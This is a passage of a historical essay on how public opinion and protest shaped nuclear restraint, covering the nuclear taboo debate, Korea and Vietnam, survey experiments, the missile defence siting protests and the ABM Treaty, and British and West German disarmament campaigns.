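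The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has made the fullest case that the public mattered. Her subject is the nuclear taboo, a shared moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) defines the taboo as the belief rather than the behaviour, because a country may refrain from using nuclear weapons for reasons other than morality, such as prudence. The taboo covers any first use, including uses that the laws of war might permit, such as a strike on a warship at sea.

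### How the bomb acquired its stigma

About 86 per cent of Americans surveyed soon after the war approved of the atomic bombings, and the Air Force planned to drop any future bombs on cities, as it had just done. But the war had also set a precedent for restraint, as armies had largely avoided using poison gas after using it in the First World War. As reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, American officials began to worry that people would see the bomb as a similar weapon to gas. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the bomb, worked to play down the evidence.

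In Tannenwald's account, the stigma grew in stages, beginning with President Truman. He refused to give the military custody of the bombs and kept the decision to use them for himself. "This isn't a military weapon," he said, because it would "wipe out women and children and unarmed people". In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped atomic bombs with lethal chemical and biological weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union, which relied on its larger conventional forces, had an interest in discrediting a weapon its rival depended on. A communist-led peace council launched the Stockholm petition against the bomb in 1950, and 500 million people signed it.

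The fallout protests began in 1954. Tannenwald thinks one of their main effects was to change people's view of nuclear weapons from very large explosives to something closer to a poison. Campaigners also attacked the weapons as immoral and pressed leaders to justify their policies. By the mid-1950s, most Americans polled favoured a policy of no first use, well before most of their leaders would consider one.

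In October 1953 Eisenhower's administration decided to treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and Dulles spent about five years arguing that small ones were ordinary weapons. In May 1957 he conceded to the National Security Council that world opinion was "not yet ready to accept" their general use in local wars. If the United States used them, he said, the world would see the country as "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier".

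This failure is Tannenwald's best evidence against the realist account, which expects powerful states to get the norms that suit them. The United States, the most powerful state, campaigned against this norm and lost. A realist can reply that the norm suited the Soviet Union very well. Tannenwald answers that Washington could have dismissed Soviet complaints as propaganda if Western activists and developing countries had not been making the same ones.

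After 1960 governments began to write parts of the taboo into agreements. Non-aligned states had become a majority in the UN General Assembly, and from 1961 they passed resolutions equating nuclear use with crimes against humanity. Later in the decade the United States accepted its first legal limit on where it could use nuclear weapons, under the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone. In 1977 and 1978 people protested against the neutron bomb, a small warhead with less blast and more radiation. President Carter shelved it, although it was hardly more inhumane than the warheads already in the American arsenal.

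Tannenwald credits protest with only part of this. She also gives weight to leaders' consciences and to precedent, which grew stronger each time a crisis passed without a nuclear strike. She allows for luck too, suggesting that the taboo might not have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

### Korea, 1953

Eisenhower inherited a stalemated war in Korea against North Korea and China, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Within weeks of taking office, on 11 February, he suggested using tactical (battlefield) atomic weapons against the Kaesong area, where the enemy was massing troops under the protection of the armistice talks, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). Dulles spoke of "the moral problem" and of Soviet success in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and said he wanted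 to "break down this false distinction". Eisenhower said that if the allies objected, Washington might ask them for three or more extra divisions instead.

On 31 March 1953, Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that they would somehow have to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons", according to the State Department's record of a special meeting. Dulles conceded that world opinion at the time ruled out using the bomb. Officials have little reason to invent a constraint they resent, so these complaints are good evidence that it existed.

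Dulles's complaints are weaker evidence about where the taboo came from. He made them a year before the Bravo test, so the fallout protests cannot have created the taboo he had in mind. He blamed the Soviet Union for it. The Stockholm petition, the arguments at the United Nations and the memory of Hiroshima are more likely sources.

The opinion that worried Eisenhower was also almost entirely foreign. At the same March meeting, a group of civilian consultants told him that the American people would support an all-out effort in Korea, and one of them wanted to use "a couple of atomic weapons" there. Eisenhower answered that the allies felt "they will be the battleground" in an atomic war with the Soviet Union. According to the State Department's record of the 174th meeting, Winston Churchill warned in December of "world-wide revulsion" if America used the weapons first, and added that the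 British feared Soviet retaliation against their cities. Much of what Washington called world opinion was therefore Europeans' fear for their own lives rather than a taboo. Eisenhower reported that Churchill seemed more concerned about the plans being announced than about their being carried out.

Nobody at these meetings is on record as saying that it would be wrong to use the bomb in Korea. Dulles mentioned morality, but as an obstacle to remove.

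The soldiers had practical doubts. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* records a meeting that March between diplomats and the Joint Chiefs, at which General Collins pointed out that the enemy was dug in along a 150-mile front and that recent tests had shown well-entrenched men surviving close to an explosion. American forces, crowded into the ports of Pusan and Inchon, were much better targets. Paul Nitze of the State Department said there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to using the bomb, but he worried that a failed strike would make the whole stockpile look less formidable. Eisenhower was less impressed by these objections. In May he suggested that atomic weapons might be cheaper than ordinary shells for clearing dugouts, and he called the bomb "simply another weapon in our arsenal", according to the State Department's record of the 143rd meeting.

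Eisenhower worried most about a wider war. On 20 May the Joint Chiefs presented a plan to expand the war beyond Korea if the armistice talks failed, which Eisenhower summed up as making it "necessary to use the atomic bomb". His "one great anxiety", according to the State Department's record of the 145th National Security Council meeting, was that Soviet aircraft would attack Japan's cities. The Council still adopted the plan as a general guide. A week earlier, according to the record of the 144th meeting, acting secretary of state Walter Bedell Smith had warned that such a course would probably make NATO fall to pieces for a time, though he thought a quick victory would bring most of the allies back.

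The armistice of July 1953 meant that Eisenhower did not have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons in Korea. Dulles later claimed that a nuclear warning to China had brought the armistice about, but Dingman's *Atomic Diplomacy During the Korean War* disputes this. Foreign opinion gave the government a reason not to use the bomb and helped to delay the decision, but in May the government was preparing to use it despite the likely reaction abroad. Korea under Eisenhower is therefore a poor example of a taboo preventing nuclear use. That October Dulles was still saying that "we must manage to remove the taboo". According to the State Department's record of the 165th meeting, Eisenhower told the military to count on nuclear weapons in a general war but not in "minor affairs".

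### Vietnam

Vietnam is a better test because the practical objections to using nuclear weapons were weaker there. *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War* (Tannenwald 2003) quotes McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, who thought that ports, bridges, railways and airfields would have made suitable targets and that nuclear strikes on them might have killed fewer people than the war did. He said that fear of nuclear retaliation by Russia or China counted "very little, if at all" in the decision not to use the weapons. The United States lost 58,000 of its own people and accepted defeat by a country without nuclear weapons.

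Some powerful men were more willing to use nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs argued in March 1964 that nuclear attacks would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese invasion. In February 1965 Eisenhower, by then retired, advised Johnson to use nuclear weapons if China entered the war, and not to feel bound by the "gentleman's agreement" of Korea. He saw that convention as the main barrier to using them, and did not think their use would increase the chance of escalation.

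Others did fear escalation. George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote in October 1964 that the Soviet Union "could not sit by" while America used nuclear weapons against China. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, thought the Chinese would act prudently and was prepared to risk a major escalation, yet he did not recommend using the bomb. He later wrote in his memoirs, "We would have worn the mark of Cain for generations to come," which suggests why. A memoir is weaker evidence than meeting minutes, but Rusk's position at the time is hard to explain by fear of escalation alone.

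American opinion was again evidence against the theory that the public restrained nuclear use. Ball expected "mounting pressure" at home to use tactical nuclear weapons if a ground war with China began, because the public would not tolerate another war like Korea.

Contemporaries also disagreed with Bundy about targets. During the 1968 siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh, the reporter Bill Downs gave his listeners two reasons against using even small nuclear weapons: the "tremendous" political repercussions around the world and the lack of targets in the area worth hitting with them. In an earlier study, the physicist Freeman Dyson and three colleagues had argued firmly against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Bundy was probably right that targets existed in the North, but the military case for using nuclear weapons around Khe Sanh was poor.

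Under Nixon, officials reconsidered the option. *Nixon White House Considered Nuclear Options Against North Vietnam, Declassified Documents Reveal* (Burr and Kimball, 2006) describes a 1969 plan called Duck Hook for a short, savage bombing campaign against the North. Two of Henry Kissinger's aides wrote that the president must decide beforehand "the fateful question of how far we will go", including whether to use tactical nuclear weapons. Nixon cancelled the operation in early October. He doubted that public support would last the three to six months it might take, and large antiwar demonstrations were due that month and the next. His secretaries of state and defense also opposed it, and Hanoi had so far ignored his threats.

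Duck Hook is the closest case in either war to American protesters blocking a possible nuclear strike, but the link is weak. The protesters were marching against the war rather than the bomb, the plan was mainly conventional, and it is unclear from the documents whether Nixon or Kissinger ever asked for nuclear options. Nixon brought up "a nuclear bomb" again in April 1972 and backed off when Kissinger and others had reservations. Tannenwald thinks both men knew that other people's beliefs constrained them, even if they did not share those beliefs.

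Officials discussed using nuclear weapons less often during the Vietnam War than during the Korean War. In 1953 the subject was on the Council's agenda repeatedly. In November 1964, when someone asked about nuclear weapons at a meeting on how to escalate the war, Robert McNamara said he could not imagine a case for considering them. Bundy thought pressure to consider them might arise, and the discussion moved on. Tannenwald would expect this from a taboo, which keeps an option from receiving serious thought. But officials who had already concluded that the bomb was more trouble than it was worth might have behaved the same way.

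### Taboo or tradition?

Deterrence is the simplest rival explanation. It explains the superpowers' restraint towards each other well, and Eisenhower's worry about Japan shows that it was already a consideration in 1953. It is less able to explain restraint in wars against states that had no bomb and whose friends seemed unlikely to use theirs on their behalf. The Soviet Union also did not use nuclear weapons in its long war in Afghanistan. Domestic opinion can hardly have held Soviet leaders back, since they did not answer to voters, but they had been campaigning abroad for a joint promise of no first use and would have looked absurd if they had then used nuclear weapons first.

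The political scientist T. V. Paul offers a more serious alternative, a tradition of non-use that he explains by prudence and reputation. Leaders see that a nuclear strike would do enormous harm, damage their country's standing and set a precedent for others. Each decision to refrain then makes the next one easier. Scott Sagan takes a similar view, and Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* traces the tradition to Korea. The two theories predict the same behaviour most of the time, so only rather specific evidence would separate them.

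| Situation | If it is a taboo | If it is a tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Officials discuss the option in private | They dismiss it without weighing it, or call it wrong | They add up the costs and decide against it |
| The bomb would clearly work better than other weapons | Attitudes hardly change | Support for using it rises |
| A strike would do little harm to the country's reputation | Reluctance remains | Reluctance fades |
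| Another state uses one | Most states condemn it and still refrain | Other states feel freer to follow |

Korea fits the right-hand column almost perfectly, while McNamara's answer in 1964 and Rusk's "mark of Cain" remark belong on the left. Nobody has observed the last situation, but Tannenwald, whose view here is fairly close to Paul's, concedes that the nuclear taboo is more fragile than the taboo on incest and that even a limited strike might set a fatal precedent.

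The choice between the two accounts matters less for judging the public's influence than it first appears, because a government can lose its reputation only if other people object to what it does. If Paul is right, leaders refrained from nuclear strikes because of the consequences they would face, including revulsion abroad. The taboo account makes the stronger claim that leaders and citizens came to share that revulsion themselves, and surveys can test whether citizens did.

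### What Americans tell pollsters

Ordinary polls seem to support Tannenwald. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that approval of Truman's decision fell from 85 per cent just after the war to 45 per cent in 2015. Sagan and Benjamin Valentino thought such figures might mislead because no poll had put people in Truman's position, with a choice between killing Japanese civilians and losing many American soldiers in an invasion.

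Survey experiments try to test whether people treat the use of nuclear weapons as taboo. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story, so that differences in the answers reflect the change in the story. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory and varied how likely each kind of weapon was to destroy it. When nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to work, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. Opposition based on a taboo should not fall like this because, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explained, a taboo should be hard to shift by changing the costs and benefits. Those who opposed the strike mostly feared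 setting a precedent that other countries might follow, which is a reason to maintain a tradition of non-use rather than a sign of a taboo.

The second experiment more closely resembled the decision to bomb Hiroshima. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave a representative sample of Americans an invented news story in July 2015. In the story, Iran had attacked an American warship, Congress had declared war, and the president could either send troops to march on Tehran or try to end the war with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. The invasion would kill 20,000 Americans. The Harvard Crimson (2017) reports Sagan's finding that 60 per cent approved of a strike that killed 100,000 civilians and almost 60 per cent approved of one that killed two million.

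When asked which option they preferred, rather than whether they would approve of the president's decision, about 56 per cent of respondents chose the smaller strike and about 48 per cent still chose the larger one, which would kill two million civilians. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes Sagan and Valentino's conclusion that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint on any president" considering nuclear use in wartime.

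Critics have mostly objected that the stories are artificial. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) complain that respondents faced "fictitious scenarios that are stripped of real political stakes", and built their own experiment around Donald Trump's remarks on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. In a real crisis people would hear from generals, churches, foreign governments and the opposition party, and the debate might last for weeks. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment and found less support when respondents first considered the ethics and legality of bombing civilians. Antinuclear campaigners have always tried to get people to consider these questions, so a movement might influence opinion more than the original result suggested. In other variations on the Iran story, run online from 2019, answers depended heavily on the context and the respondent.

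Later work has not restored the case for a firm public taboo, however. In 2022, Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino reported little sign of one in Britain, France or Israel either. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a recent article on why states refrain from using nuclear weapons, raises a further difficulty with low-yield, precisely guided weapons, whose supposed ability to spare civilians could make their use more likely. If so, newer technology has strengthened the argument Dulles made in the 1950s.

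Schwartz (2024) asked whether foreign publics might oppose nuclear use when Americans would not. He quoted NSC-68, a secret American strategy paper of 1950, which predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that many more people in Western Europe would doubt its justice. His experiments in the United States and India varied which country used the bomb. Writing in Lawfare, he reported that respondents were no less supportive when an ally or partner struck than when their own government did. Between 37 and 54 per cent backed nuclear use by a foreign country. However, the targets in his scenarios had no nuclear weapons, and no respondents lived on the likely battlefield of a war that might follow, as Europeans did in 1953.

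It is puzzling that publics helped create a restraint on nuclear use that they support so weakly in surveys. The Cold War record partly explains this. NSC-68, Eisenhower's consultants and George Ball all predicted that Americans would accept or even demand nuclear use, much as Sagan and Valentino's respondents did in 2015. Officials who worried about opinion had in mind opinion in London, Bonn and Tokyo, or at the United Nations, so a survey of Americans measures an opinion that was never the main source of restraint.

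The rest of the answer may lie with the people who make the decision. Reid Pauly studied Cold War wargames in which American officials and experts played out crises, and found them reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Such people had spent years hearing from allies, protesters and eventually each other that the bomb was different. Their reluctance can last without much support from the wider public, but the officials who replace them may not share it. A president who did not share it, and who could say that a strike would save American soldiers, would probably have majority approval initially.

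## Local protest against missile defence and the ABM Treaty of 1972

The public opinion that made American officials hesitate to use nuclear weapons was mostly foreign, but in the dispute over missile defence it was American. Much of it came from people who did not want nuclear missiles near their homes. Their protests ended one version of the system within months. They did not stop its replacement, but they helped make Congress so reluctant to fund it that President Nixon gave up most of it in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

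### What a missile defence was supposed to do

An anti-ballistic missile system tries to destroy warheads before they reach their targets. The American design of the 1960s used two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. Spinardi (2010) explains in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* that the long-range Spartan could reach warheads at altitudes of up to a hundred miles, but might be wasted on decoys there. The short-range Sprint would attack whatever got through, after the atmosphere had slowed the lighter decoys and exposed the real warheads. However, a Sprint battery could protect only a small area.

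Critics feared that such a shield would speed up the arms race. Each superpower deterred the other by threatening to retaliate, so if Moscow thought American defences might weaken its retaliation, it would build more missiles to get through them. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000) reproduces a 1965 report in which the president's science advisers gave this warning even about a system meant for use against China. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, later said that a thin defence could grow into one "facilitating a first strike". Such a defence would help a country that struck first because it would have to stop only the few missiles its enemy had left.

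McNamara, still Secretary of Defense, shared these worries and turned down the Army's requests for years. President Johnson overruled him in 1967. China had just tested a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet premier had refused to discuss limits on defences, and Johnson expected the Republicans to accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election. Fear of the voters therefore helped start the programme. McNamara announced a limited system against China, called Sentinel, but used much of the speech to argue against missile defence.

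### Sentinel reaches the suburbs

The Army planned to install Sentinel in fifteen areas, ten of them major cities. Lang (2015), in *SMDC History*, puts the initial deployment at 480 Spartan and 192 Sprint missiles. Boston came first. According to *Sentinel Site Set for Boston Area* (1968), in Army Research and Development Newsmagazine, one large radar would go to North Andover, 22 miles north of the city, and the launchers to nearby Camp Curtis Guild.

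Around Chicago, Army engineers began test drilling at five possible sites. One was inside the village of Westchester, where a physicist from Argonne National Laboratory noticed the work and alerted the Chicago press (Selk, 1969, *Sentinel in the Backyard*). Residents feared that a warhead might explode by accident, and they resented losing good land. They also worried that the bases would attract enemy missiles, and the Federation of American Scientists made the same argument. Critics called the sites "megaton magnets". Representative Sidney Yates of Illinois told a U.S. House hearing that protest had arisen in Chicago, Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles. Time's *Shelving the Safeguard* describes mothers and scholars marching to the slogan "No bombs in the backyard!"

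Few of these complaints concerned the arms race itself, and a government could answer most of them by building somewhere else, but they changed the politics of the weapon. Time's *The ABM*, written early in 1969, said that a system discussed for many years had suddenly aroused such passion mainly because the Army had started choosing sites, and the neighbours objected so loudly that their representatives had to take notice. Members of Congress who already disliked Sentinel also realised that the next defence budget might be their last chance to stop it.

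On 29 January 1969 the Army held a public meeting in Boston at which opponents spoke. According to the enthusiasts' site nuclearabms.info, the meeting prompted Senator Edward Kennedy to write to Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense. On 6 February Laird halted Sentinel, President Johnson's missile defence system, while the Nixon administration reviewed it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said the aim was "to pull the teeth of public criticism". On 10 March Bryce Harlow, another adviser, told Nixon that Sentinel had "no chance whatsoever" in the Senate.

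Harlow's note is good evidence of public influence, since he wrote it privately, four days before Nixon announced Safeguard. The new plan used nearly the same equipment as Sentinel, but its first two sites would protect fields of Minuteman missiles in Montana and North Dakota. Up to ten more would follow, most to give the population a thin defence against China or an accidental launch. Public pressure was not the only reason for the change, because Laird and his department already preferred defending missiles to defending cities. The Federation of American Scientists (1969) conceded that Safeguard was "perhaps less provocative" than Sentinel but still opposed it.

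### The Senate vote of August 1969

Safeguard moved the missiles out of the suburbs, but opposition in Washington continued. Congress had traditionally relied on government experts for advice about weapons. From 6 March it also heard testimony from outside scientists, many of whom opposed the system. The opponents included every former presidential science adviser and Herbert York, who had once directed the Pentagon's research. The White House looked for scientists who would support its side. Kissinger sent Harlow the names of people who "probably favor the ABM", under the heading "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM".

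Harlow had estimated in March that even the modified plan would lose 58 to 42. Nixon lobbied senators hard, and on 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50. Vice President Spiro Agnew saved Safeguard with his tie-breaking vote.

Cameron regards the vote as an early sign of a wider revolt, in which anger over Vietnam turned into opposition to the whole militarised policy of containing communism. This must explain much of the vote, because fifteen Sentinel areas could account for only about thirty senators, so many of the fifty opponents came from states where the Army had never planned a base. But the war and the scientists' objections were well established by the summer of 1968, and Congress still voted money that year to start building Sentinel. The siting dispute best explains why the revolt focused on this weapon a few months later.

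The objectors also had an easier task than the campaigners against nuclear tests. A test ban needed a president willing to negotiate, a Soviet leader willing to sign and two-thirds of the Senate. Stopping Safeguard needed only a majority in Congress to refuse the money, a power that Congress later used to cut the MX missile. Siting disputes also draw in people who would never join a disarmament group, because each proposed interceptor site has neighbours, and those neighbours have a representative in Congress.

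### From the Senate to the treaty

The superpowers limited missile defences through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) combined a statistical analysis with case studies and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control. His book from the same year includes a study of the ABM protests, and its chapter on the period is called "The decision to begin SALT".

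The claim can apply only to Nixon's decision to open arms talks. *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) records that the American and Soviet governments discussed holding talks at a summit in 1967, and that Johnson announced in July 1968 that they had agreed to begin. The siting protests had barely started by then. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August ended Johnson's plans, but on the day Nixon took office Moscow said it was still willing to talk. Nixon was in less of a hurry, and he and Kissinger first hoped to use the prospect of talks to get Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. The talks opened in November 1969, three months after the Senate vote, but the timing alone cannot show that protest or the vote made them start sooner.

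The effect on the terms is easier to trace. Spinardi's account gives the main positions on missile defence:

| Date | Proposal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | United States: one site each, around the capital | Soviet Union promptly accepts |
| August 1970 | United States: a complete ban, tied to limits on offensive weapons | Soviet Union prefers a separate deal on the April lines |
| March 1971 | United States: four American sites at missile fields, one Soviet site at Moscow | Soviet Union calls it "manifestly inequitable" |
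| Later | United States: three sites to one | Soviet Union refuses |
| Basis of the May 1972 treaty | Soviet Union: two sites each, one at the capital and one at a missile field | United States at first refuses, then accepts |

The American position kept changing partly because of Congress. The Soviet Union already had a system around Moscow, so a limit of one capital site each suited it. The United States had no site at Washington, and the Senate would not endorse one. Kissinger's staff worried that residents would object to interceptors nearby, and that people elsewhere would protest against defending "politicians and generals but not ordinary people". In January 1971 Kissinger complained that the government was building a population defence "which we can't have", justifying a missile defence "which won't work" and negotiating a Washington defence "we don't want". The March 1971 proposal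 was meant to bring the American offer into line with what Congress had approved.

By then Nixon also needed a diplomatic success. Cameron argues that in late 1970, with no progress over Vietnam or China, the White House sped up the arms talks to show that Nixon's strategy for peace was producing results. In May 1971 the two sides agreed to combine an ABM treaty with some limits on offensive missiles. Nixon privately shared many of his conservative critics' doubts about the result. A few weeks before signing, he said, "The real question is whether the Americans give a damn anymore." Cameron thinks Nixon could not have got a better deal, because Congress was resisting new weapons while the Soviet arsenal grew.

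Raymond Garthoff, a State Department member of the American delegation, wrote that the 1969 debate at first made Nixon a keener supporter of missile defence, but also showed that political support would not last, which made him "more ready to limit (and trade)" the system. This qualifies Knopf's general conclusion that protest has little influence on the details once serious negotiations begin. The protesters had no say in what the diplomats wrote, but Congress's refusals limited what the diplomats could plausibly offer.

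The protests' influence sometimes worked against a stricter treaty. In 1970 Moscow accepted an American offer to limit each country to one missile defence site, but the 1972 treaty allowed two. Kissinger had his own reasons for disliking the earlier offer, but the Senate's hostility to a Washington site also made it harder for the United States to stand by it. The two governments reduced the limit to one site each only in 1974, when it was clear that Congress would not pay for a second American site.

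### Would Safeguard have failed without the protests?

Safeguard's technical weakness is a strong rival explanation. Burr shows that Nixon's own science advisers doubted the system, and that the Army's missile defence agency and Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, privately agreed with much of their criticism. Bell told the administration in April 1970 that Safeguard would meet its specifications but contribute very little to its military missions. According to one Army analysis, the first two sites would save only twenty Minuteman missiles in an all-out Soviet attack. The full programme cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

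But most of these doubts were old. The science advisers had argued against deployment in 1965, and Johnson deployed anyway. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, told him in March 1969 that Safeguard "can't really do the job", and Nixon announced it three days later. For Spinardi, the real mystery is how anyone ever approved such a system. Its technical weaknesses gave Congress good reasons to refuse money, but they had not stopped two presidents, and protest helped get legislators to listen to the objections.

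The protests may have weakened the technical case for missile defence. Sentinel's designers expected a handful of crude Chinese missiles, so they gave each site a single large missile-guidance radar. Safeguard used the same radars to protect Minuteman fields against a Soviet attack, in which one hit on the radar could leave a whole field undefended. The Army wanted two radars at each site but did not get them. Nixon's compromise had moved the equipment away from angry voters and given it a job it was poorly suited to. Sentinel also had serious faults, since decoys could have defeated its defence of the cities.

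Contrary to the other part of the rival account, the Soviet government wanted to avoid a race in defences but the American government did not. By November 1969 Semenov was telling the Americans that they should "curb, halt" and even reverse the technology. Nixon wanted twelve sites, and in May 1969 Kissinger advised him that a complete ban was "probably not in our interest". Soviet preferences made a treaty possible, but Nixon's own preferences do not explain why he accepted such tight limits.

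A stronger objection to crediting the movement is that Safeguard may have helped produce the treaty. Nixon told Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, that he needed the system "as a bargaining chip with the Russians", and he made the same claim in his memoirs. Spinardi doubts that this was Nixon's only purpose, because he would hardly have pressed for population defences that Congress was likely to oppose if he had wanted only a bargaining chip. Still, missile defence was the Soviet Union's greatest concern in the talks. If one more senator had voted against Safeguard, Moscow would have had less reason to make concessions on offensive weapons. The movement's narrow defeat may have helped arms control more than a victory would have, because it left Nixon with a programme to trade and little hope of expanding it.

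Safeguard's one completed site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in the autumn of 1975. Within days the House voted to shut it down, and the Senate followed in November. Burr calls this the first time Congress had independently ended a nuclear weapons programme. Offensive weapons faced no comparable restraint. The agreement that accompanied the treaty froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States went ahead with missiles that carried several warheads. Maurer, a historian of the talks, argues that American leaders used the negotiations to channel the competition towards areas of American advantage. Critics had warned that defences would drive both sides to build more warheads, but warhead numbers kept rising after the treaty had almost eliminated defences, so fear of defences cannot have been the only cause.

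## Campaigns to give up nuclear weapons in Britain, West Germany and New Zealand

The Americans who fought Sentinel mostly wanted the Army to keep its missiles away from their homes, but campaigners in Britain, West Germany and New Zealand wanted their whole country to renounce nuclear weapons, or to turn away an ally's, whatever other governments did. In Britain this policy was called unilateral disarmament, or unilateralism. It requires no treaty with the Soviet Union, so a campaign has to win over only its own government. The New Zealand campaign succeeded in doing that, but the British and West German campaigns failed.

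### CND and the Labour vote of 1960

In November 1957, soon after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, the writer J. B. Priestley proposed in the New Statesman that the country should give the weapon up. Aneurin Bevan, the hero of the Labour Party's left wing, had just disappointed supporters of unilateral disarmament by speaking against it at the party conference. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) held its first public meeting in February 1958, and 5,000 people came. Its founders were mostly well-known, middle-class figures who hoped to convert Labour before it next won an election.

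The Easter marches made CND famous. *Die Anti-Atomwaffen-Proteste in der Bundesrepublik und in Großbritannien* (2003), a comparison of the British and West German protests, reports that about 10,000 people gathered in Trafalgar Square in 1958 and that a thousand of them walked the full eighty kilometres to the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. In 1960 the march ran from Aldermaston to London, and between 60,000 and 100,000 people attended the closing rally. By then CND had more than 450 local groups. It kept no national membership list until the later 1960s, so turnout is the best guide to its early size.

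The wider public was a good deal less keen. Gallup repeatedly asked Britons whether they would approve if their country gave up its hydrogen bombs even if others did not:

| Date | Give up (%) | Keep (%) |
|---|---|---|
| February 1958 | 22 | 58 |
| May 1960 | 33 | 51 |
| October 1961 | 21 | 62 |
| January–February 1963 | 29 | 54 |
| September 1980 | 21 | 67 |
| November 1982 | 29 | 61 |
| May 1983 | 20 | 73 |
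| January 1987 | 34 | 55 |

The low figure for October 1961 came weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Support never approached a majority, but it persisted. In *Bruce's Tribe*, Rai lists 24 British polls taken between 1954 and 2015, and at least a fifth of respondents favoured unilateral disarmament in 21 of them.

CND's greatest success came at Labour's conference in Scarborough in October 1960. Trade unions dominated these conferences through the block vote, under which a union cast one vote per affiliated member, all on the same side. Frank Cousins, the leader of the transport workers and a unilateralist, had a million votes. *The Campaign for Democratic Socialism 1960-1964* (Brivati, 1992) reports that the conference rejected the leadership's defence policy by 297,000 votes, passed the transport workers' resolution by 43,000 and passed a more plainly unilateralist one from the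 engineers by 407,000.

The two sides were closer than these votes suggest. The leadership had already promised that Britain would carry out no more nuclear tests, would not use nuclear weapons first and would cease to be an independent nuclear power. The main remaining dispute was whether Britain could belong to NATO, which relied on American nuclear weapons. Hugh Gaitskell, the party leader, told the delegates that anyone who was a unilateralist on principle was "driven to becoming a neutralist", and promised to "fight and fight and fight again" to reverse the decision.

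Labour's voters seem to have been on his side. The Socialist Party of Great Britain's *The Leader and the Labour Party*, written just after the conference, cites a poll in which more than four in five Labour supporters thought that Britain and America should keep the bomb. The Daily Herald, which published the poll, supported the bomb, and the question seems to have assumed that Russia would keep its own. But biased wording can't explain all of such a wide gap. CND had won over activists and some union leaders, but not most of the Labour supporters on whose behalf they voted.

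Gaitskell's supporters took advantage of this gap. They had been planning a pressure group, the Campaign for Democratic Socialism, since the spring. Its organiser, Bill Rodgers, marked possible allies on lists of union delegates and sent them speeches, draft amendments and a leaflet called *Ten Points on Defence*. Unions casting about 2.5 million votes had backed the leadership's policy in 1960. A year later, at Blackpool, unions casting about 4 million votes backed it, because the engineers, the railwaymen and others had changed sides. Brivati judges the group's influence significant but never decisive. The group also tried to win over the boilermakers, who stayed unilateralist.

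CND declined soon afterwards. Its demand that Britain leave NATO went too far for many early supporters, and a breakaway group, the Committee of 100, staged sit-down protests that drew press coverage but alienated the public. The test ban then removed one of CND's main grievances. In April 1963, Stuart Hall still thought that Harold Wilson, Labour's new leader, had moved towards unilateralism, in an article reprinted in *From the NS archive* (2021). Wilson won the 1964 election but kept Polaris, the submarine-launched missile that his Conservative predecessors had arranged to buy from the United States.

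### West Germany's blocked referendums

The West German government of Konrad Adenauer, a Christian Democrat, wanted to equip its new army with aircraft and missiles that could deliver nuclear warheads, which would stay in American custody. In March 1958 the opposition Social Democrats, with money from the trade unions, launched a campaign called Kampf dem Atomtod ("fight atomic death") to stop this.

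Unlike CND, the Social Democrats' campaign had a majority of the public on its side. More than 70 per cent of West Germans opposed nuclear arms for the army, and about 325,000 people joined the protests between April and the end of June, not counting the usual May Day crowds. Adenauer was concerned enough to invite his party's leaders in the state parliaments to the party executive's meeting on 25 April. The minutes, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, record him explaining that he did so because the main item, the Social Democrats' campaign, was so important.

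The Christian Democrats had an absolute majority in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, so the Social Democrats could not win a vote there. They instead proposed a consultative referendum limited to the question on which most voters agreed with them. The Bundestag's *31. Sitzung* (1958) records the long debate on their bill, which the majority then defeated. Hamburg and Bremen, where Social Democrats led the government, passed laws to hold their own referendums, and towns in Hesse planned local ones.

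The federal government took all three states to the Constitutional Court, which ruled against them on 30 July 1958. The judges held that defence was a federal matter and that a state could not organise a vote to put pressure on the federal government. They also found that Hesse had broken its duty of loyalty to the federation by letting its towns go ahead with votes.

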